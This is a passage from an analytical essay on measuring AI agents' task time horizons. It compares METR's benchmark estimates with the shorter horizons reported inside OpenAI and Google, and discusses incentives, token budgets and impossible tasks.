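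Incentives differ as well. A contractor may give up on a task that is going badly, especially if the pay does not depend on the result, while a harness can keep an agent working until the limit. Kwa says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which is why METR ignores failed attempts. Ignoring those failures is reasonable, but the same rule also excludes people who failed because the task was hard, which makes hard tasks look shorter. An evaluator can reduce the problem by paying a bonus for good results, asking people who stop early why they did, and publishing the number of failures along with the times.

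There is also no obvious way to give agents and people equal resources. METR acknowledged in a July 2026 note that the time horizon does not fully specify how many tokens or experiments an agent may use. This matters little if the agent stops improving long before it costs as much as a person, but it matters more for current models, as AISI's cybersecurity tests with larger token budgets showed. Comparing agents and people on the same task by cost handles this better, because it shows the agent's score at every level of spending.

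### Shorter horizons inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents do far worse on companies' real work than METR's measure suggests. He calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For the best models of 1 September 2026, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

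OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are estimates from drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

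| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and it had hardly risen since March, which fits his claim that this horizon is growing slowly. But the estimate depends on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, it would be 24 minutes. The 50% horizon is closer to the data and grew faster, doubling about every five months, and METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long. These figures support only the OpenAI half of the claim, and the Google half depends on Naam's reading of the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

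The benchmark side of the 133-fold ratio is also an extrapolation, based on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. METR's 27 hours is a horizon at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, the matching figure would be around 5 hours. That would be 27 times the 12 minutes inside OpenAI, which is still a very large gap but much smaller than 133-fold.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how OpenAI and METR measure task length. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, so a job that takes one of them an hour might take METR's contractors several hours and count as a longer task. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices changed between March and October. As agents improve, people may give them harder or vaguer work, which would hold down the success rate. Researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would raise it.

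OpenAI's description of its agents shows how much the choice of measure matters. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks that long and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks, particularly if many of those are poorly defined.

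Real requests can also be impossible, an objection Naam lists himself. METR removes broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and even a perfect one would have an 80% horizon near zero. A company could estimate the share of impossible requests by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed. That would also provide measured times to replace researchers' guesses about how long the work takes.
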